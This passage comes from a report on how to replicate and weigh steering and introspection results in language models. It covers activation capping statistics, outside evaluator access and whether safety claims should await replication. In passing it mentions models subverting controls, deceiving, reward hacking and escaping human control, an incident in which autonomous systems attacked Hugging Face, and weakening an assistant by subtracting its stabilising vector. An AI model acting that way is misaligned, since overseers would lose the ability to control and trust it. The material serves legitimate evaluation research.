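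Macar, Yang and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They find that detection works across varied prompts with no false alarms, and is strongest when the model speaks as a post-trained assistant. Lindsey, who did the original research, is a co-author, so this is not an independent replication. They also find that the mechanisms behind introspection and refusal conflict in many current models. Some components carry evidence of the injection, while others keep the model from reporting it. If this is right, Llama might contain the same evidence as Claude but suppress the report. The paper cites Lederman and Mahowald, who replicated the injection experiment in open models and examined whether a steered model notices an anomaly only because the steering makes the text it reads seem unusual.

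### Why results in other models don't settle claims about Claude

A failure to replicate the result in Llama may come from the model's size, its training or the way the outside researcher reconstructed the method. The researcher who tested Llama 405B tentatively concludes that Anthropic's post-training, probably together with the scale of its largest models, makes introspection possible. The failed replication is consistent with that conclusion. It is also consistent with Claude being unable to introspect and the original experiment having measured something else, and tests on Llama can't distinguish between these explanations.

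Successful replications in other models also provide limited evidence about Claude. Finding valence in Gemma makes it more plausible that Claude represents valence in a similar way, since both models learned from large amounts of human writing. It provides little support for the claim that emotion vectors drive Claude's choices, because whether they do depends on Claude's later layers and post-training. In Hong's tests, the vectors tracked emotions much as Claude's did but had almost none of the same effect on preferences.

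Criticisms of a method apply to Claude more readily than results from other models do. Sridharan's objection to counting "yes" answers applies to any model, so Lindsey's control is weaker than it seemed. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the better control would show, though. Sridharan and the Llama researcher agreed in an online exchange that settling the question would require running his matching test on Claude, and that only Anthropic can do so. Shiller likewise argues that other explanations now cover much of the evidence from open models, so researchers with special access have to show that their models are different.

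## How to run an independent replication and weigh its result

Activation capping makes a good example of a claim to replicate. Lu and colleagues report that it cuts harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark scores, and anyone can download the two models they capped. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt the Assistant Axis but did not test the cap. A team that wanted to test it would take five steps:

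1. State the claim narrowly enough that a result could contradict it.
2. Decide what will count as success before collecting any answers.
3. Rerun the original code on the original data.
4. Rebuild the method from its written description and test it on new prompts.
5. Change the judge, the prompts, the language and the model, one at a time.

### The claim and the pass mark

A testable claim would be that capping layers 46 to 53 of Qwen 3 32B at the published threshold makes harmful answers less common when a prompt assigns a villainous persona, and lowers accuracy on four named benchmarks by no more than two points. Llama, other kinds of attack and long conversations would each need their own test. "Capping keeps models safe" is too vague to disprove, because its defenders could blame any bad result on the choice of model or attack.

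The team then needs a pass mark. It might require that the whole 95% interval for the reduction lie above 30 percentage points, and that random directions of the same size do clearly worse. Requiring a 60% reduction would be too strict, because the published figure is probably somewhat optimistic. But the team shouldn't accept just any reduction, since random vectors can also change a model's behaviour.

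Xu and Sun show how detailed such a plan can be. They froze the vectors, strengths and rules before the main test, and used a fixed rule to pick the test dilemmas before generating any steered answers to them. To count as useful, a vector had to raise its target score by at least 1/12, or half a point on a six-point rubric, and beat random vectors by at least 1/24. It could lower coherence and factual accuracy by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raise refusals by no more than two percentage points. They later repeated the main test on two new sets of dilemmas, one of eight and one of sixteen, and reached the same conclusion.

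Xu and Sun also had a positive control, a condition in which the effect ought to appear. They required a written instruction to separate the two ethical theories, because otherwise a failure to separate them by steering might only have shown that the judge couldn't tell them apart. For capping, the team should check that the attacks succeed on the uncapped model about as often as in the original study. If the model gives harmful answers 20% of the time instead of 80%, the team hasn't recreated the original conditions and can't conclude much about the cap.

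### Rerunning, rebuilding and varying

Rerunning the code shows only whether the published numbers follow from the published materials, but it can uncover details that a paper's summary leaves out. Kelkar and colleagues split their questions in half at random several times, each time choosing steering strengths on one half and testing on the other. When they reconstructed their released workflow, they found that 18 to 22 of the 150 test questions in each split also appeared in the tuning half of another split. They have not measured how much this affected their results.

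Ding and colleagues released every individual evaluation behind their results, and one command reproduces every figure and result. An outsider can therefore check the analysis without paying to query the 23 models again.

Someone who hasn't seen the code should do the rebuild, working from the paper. If the original code produces the effect but the rebuild doesn't, the paper may have left out an important detail, such as which end of the axis percentiles are counted from, or the effect may come from a bug in the code. The rebuild should also use new prompts, in case the original ones happened to favor the effect.

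The judge is the easiest thing to vary, since a second judge can rescore the saved answers. The prompt is the next easiest, including details that seem trivial, such as the order of the answers. Kelkar and colleagues report that Gemma 2 27B has a 93% bias toward whichever answer is labelled A, so they showed every question in both orders. A replication using only one order would have measured mostly this bias.

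Replicating the result in a new language requires checked translations and a recalibrated threshold, and using a new model also requires a new steering strength. Kelkar and colleagues used a strength of 2,000 on Gemma but 200 on Qwen, whose activations are smaller. At 2,000, a random vector made Qwen repeat itself without answering. The team should decide in advance how to rescale the strength, for instance as a fraction of the typical activation length.

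If the team changes both the model and the judge and the effect disappears, it can't tell which change was responsible. Changing one thing at a time avoids this but can miss effects that depend on a combination of changes. A judge may be reliable in English but poor in Swahili, so people should check its scores by scoring a sample of answers themselves in every language the claim covers.

### What the developer has to release

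| Step | What outsiders need |
|---|---|
| State the claim | The exact model version, the intervention, the kinds of prompt covered and the size of the claimed effect |
| Set the pass mark | The original analysis plan, every setting the developer tried, and the result for each answer |
| Rerun the code | Code with software versions and random seeds, vectors, thresholds, prompts, raw answers, judge scores, and the weights or another way to run the model |
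| Rebuild the method | The full recipe, including the prompts that elicited the trait, the filter, the layer, the tokens, the scaling and the judge's instructions |
| Vary one thing at a time | The chat template, a sample of answers scored by people, and the data behind each threshold |

For an agent, the list should also include the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, warns that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Two teams that test the same model in different harnesses may therefore get different results.

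Replicating a claim about training requires the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ai2, a nonprofit that develops open models, cites one use of a full release. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used Ai2's open post-training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes, which it could not have done with the weights alone.

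### How certain is a 48-point drop?

Suppose uncapped Qwen gives harmful answers to 80% of the attacks, and the cap reduces this by 60%, to 32%. With 200 independent answers in each condition, that is 160 harmful answers without the cap and 64 with it. The difference is 48 percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{200}+\frac{0.32\times 0.68}{200}}\approx 0.043.$$

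The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is about 39.5 to 56.5 points, well above the pass mark of 30. As a relative reduction, that is about 50% to 68%. Even this clear result could barely distinguish the paper's "nearly 60%" from the "roughly 50%" in Anthropic's summary.

The same sample size is far too small to show that the cap does no damage. If accuracy on a benchmark is 80% with and without the cap, 200 questions per condition give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −8 to +8 points. To rule out a drop of two points, the team would need more than 3,000 questions per condition, though fewer if it gives both versions the same questions and compares their answers to each one.

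The interval for harmful answers also assumes that the 200 answers are unrelated. Suppose the team used 40 prompts and collected five answers to each. Some attacks work almost every time and others almost never, so answers to the same prompt tend to agree. A standard correction multiplies the variance by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where *m* is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. If *m* is 5 and ρ is 0.5, the variance triples. The 200 answers are then worth only about 67 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 33 to 63 points.

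Using the same prompts in both conditions recovers some precision, because differences in how well the attacks work partly cancel out. The team can account for both effects by resampling whole prompts. It draws 40 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, recomputes the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recomputed differences is the interval. Ding and colleagues did this 10,000 times, but resampled positions in the coding session instead of prompts.

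Collecting more answers doesn't reduce judge error. If a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones, true rates of 80% and 32% appear as 74% and about 36%, so a true drop of 48 points is measured as about 38. An error that differs between conditions can also make the cap look more effective than it is. Suppose capped answers sound more polite, which makes the judge miss a fifth of the harmful ones, but it makes no other mistakes. A measured rate of 32% would then correspond to a true rate of 40%, and the real drop would be 40 points. Human raters should score samples from both conditions to detect such a difference.

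The calculation so far describes a single vector, whereas the claim is about a procedure for making vectors. Each extraction gives a slightly different vector, and possibly a different threshold. If the drop varies between extractions with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error rises from 4.3 to

$$\sqrt{4.3^2+5^2}\approx 6.6 \text{ points},$$

and the interval becomes about 35 to 61. The team can estimate this variation only by repeating the extraction several times and testing the behaviour produced by each vector. With both the repeated prompts and the variation between vectors, the interval runs from about 30 to 66 points, so a result that looked comfortable only just passes.

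### What each outcome should change

How much a result should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. Suppose someone gives the capping claim a 50% chance of being true, and a careful direct replication would succeed 80% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A success then raises their confidence to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.1}\approx 89\%,$$

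and a failure lowers it to about 18%.

A test on another model is weaker evidence because the effect could be real in Qwen but absent elsewhere. If such a test would succeed 50% of the time when the original claim is true and 20% when it is false, success would raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 71%. Failure would lower it from 50% to 38%. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why the outcomes in the table deserve different responses.

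| Outcome | Confidence in the claim about the original model | Confidence that the effect is general |
|---|---|---|
| The original code does not produce the published numbers | Falls sharply until someone finds the cause | Falls |
| The original code produces the published numbers | Rises slightly | Hardly changes |
| The rebuilt method passes on new prompts | Rises a lot | Rises slightly |
| The rebuilt method passes with a smaller effect | Rises, but for the smaller effect | Rises slightly |
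| The interval includes both zero and the published effect | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| The whole interval lies below the pass mark, and the positive control worked | Falls a lot | Falls |
| Random vectors work just as well | Falls a lot for the explanation, less for the effect | Falls |
| The effect disappears when people score the answers | Falls a lot | Falls |
| The effect appears in the original model but not in others | Does not fall | Falls a lot |
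| The original model is closed, and the effect appears in an open one | Rises slightly | Rises |

An interval that includes both zero and the published effect means that the team collected too little data to tell them apart, though it is easily misreported as a failed replication. If a result appears with only one of the two judges, the answers need a closer reading, since either judge could be wrong.

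### Working inside the companies

Replicating an activation experiment on Claude or GPT requires the developer's cooperation. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators access from inside the company.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

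On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators. Two of them have described their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Access described |
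|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Answers sampled from checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records |
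| Transluce, for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals |

Only Goodfire's description explicitly includes a model's internals. Transluce's list covers text and documents. METR will sample answers from a checkpoint, which doesn't require reading its activations. METR's access at Anthropic could extend to activations, but the EconoTimes report refers only to internal tools. Apollo Research will get tools and computing power for its own tests, which might also allow it to study activations. None of the stated tasks is to repeat a published experiment on personas, such as Lindsey's introspection test with Sridharan's better control.

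Goodfire is also the evaluator whose work is least directed at the public. OpenAI says the primary audience is its own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

The terms restrict what the other evaluators can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can say how the redactions affect its conclusions. It needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent evidence to publish something it learned from an employee. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's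 board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says the scopes are narrow, only two of the evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

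Talking to employees matters for a replication because papers rarely record every setting that failed. But an evaluator still can't repeat a steering experiment without being able to read or change the model's activations.

### Should a safety claim have to wait for a replication?

A rule could require an independent replication before anyone relies on a safety claim, though researchers could still publish without one. For example, if a developer wanted to drop another safeguard because the cap made it seem unnecessary, someone outside the company would first have to confirm that the cap works.

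The main argument for such a rule is that developers judge their own work and benefit from a favourable answer. OpenAI values outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation". Outsiders with access to the evidence have reached different conclusions from the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After its May review of an earlier report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. These were reviews of arguments, not replications, but they show that outside review can change what a developer tells the public.

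Replication also matters because steering results have often changed with the model, the judge or the layer. A developer who relies on a single test could easily be relying on a result that depends on a detail of that test.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing and verifying is premature, because companies don't usually make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. This is a serious objection to requiring a replication of a claim like "our model is safe". It applies less to persona research, where a claim can specify a model, a vector, a set of prompts and a percentage. A replication rule might encourage developers to make such specific claims. But confirming that a cap reduces harmful role-play would still not show whether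 the model would try to escape human control.

The cost of replication is easiest to justify when a lot depends on the claim. Collecting 400 short answers from an open model is cheap, but EconoTimes notes that testing a complete agent is still expensive. Good tools can reduce the work needed for later tests. For example, Ding and colleagues store their measurements by session and condition, so when they add a session, they only need to evaluate that one.

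An evaluator's independence also depends on who funds it. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but they give it significant free access to their models, which it uses. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs but doesn't pay its staff. Anthropic plans to propose, by 15 December, ways governments could support embedded evaluators, including funding. Public money would remove one source of dependence, but evaluators would still need the company to give them access.

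A harder objection to answer is that replication takes time. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, almost four months later. A developer that waited that long before using each safeguard could leave users less protected. A sensible rule would therefore let the developer add an unreplicated safeguard at once, but not remove an existing one because of it. An outside team could also prepare its tests in advance and run them on each new version.

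Testing only the final model would miss some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents that arose earlier in development, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. Replicators would also need access to the training run to check a claim that preventative steering kept a bad trait from developing.

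Companies also object that outsiders would see trade secrets. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The usual reply is to give outsiders confidential access. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and refers to the most sensitive unreleased models only by codename.

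Confidential access works less well when other people have to rely on the conclusion. Liam Byrne, who chairs a UK House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted METR report on AI research at the company. Anthropic declined because the redacted material could help other developers move faster. In a letter of 4 December, Byrne (2026) accepted there was a case for not publishing it but asked for a confidential copy, since his committee has to judge the same risks. Without one, the committee has to trust METR's judgement, which is better than trusting Anthropic's but doesn't meet Cotra's demand for public evidence. For a steering claim, the developer could usually publish the prompts, the scoring rules and the measured effect while keeping the weights private.

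Wider access also makes misuse easier. Someone can weaken the assistant by subtracting the vector that stabilises it, and attackers can use a file of successful attacks. For open-weight models, withholding the vector provides little protection, because anyone with the published method can extract it again. The attack prompts are more sensitive, so a developer could publish a sample and give the full set to vetted teams.

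With closed models, the greater danger is that someone steals access from the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint exposed by mistake. METR believes they accessed no sensitive information, but considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Working on the developer's own equipment, as METR does at Anthropic and Transluce will at OpenAI, reduces this risk because the model doesn't have to leave the company.
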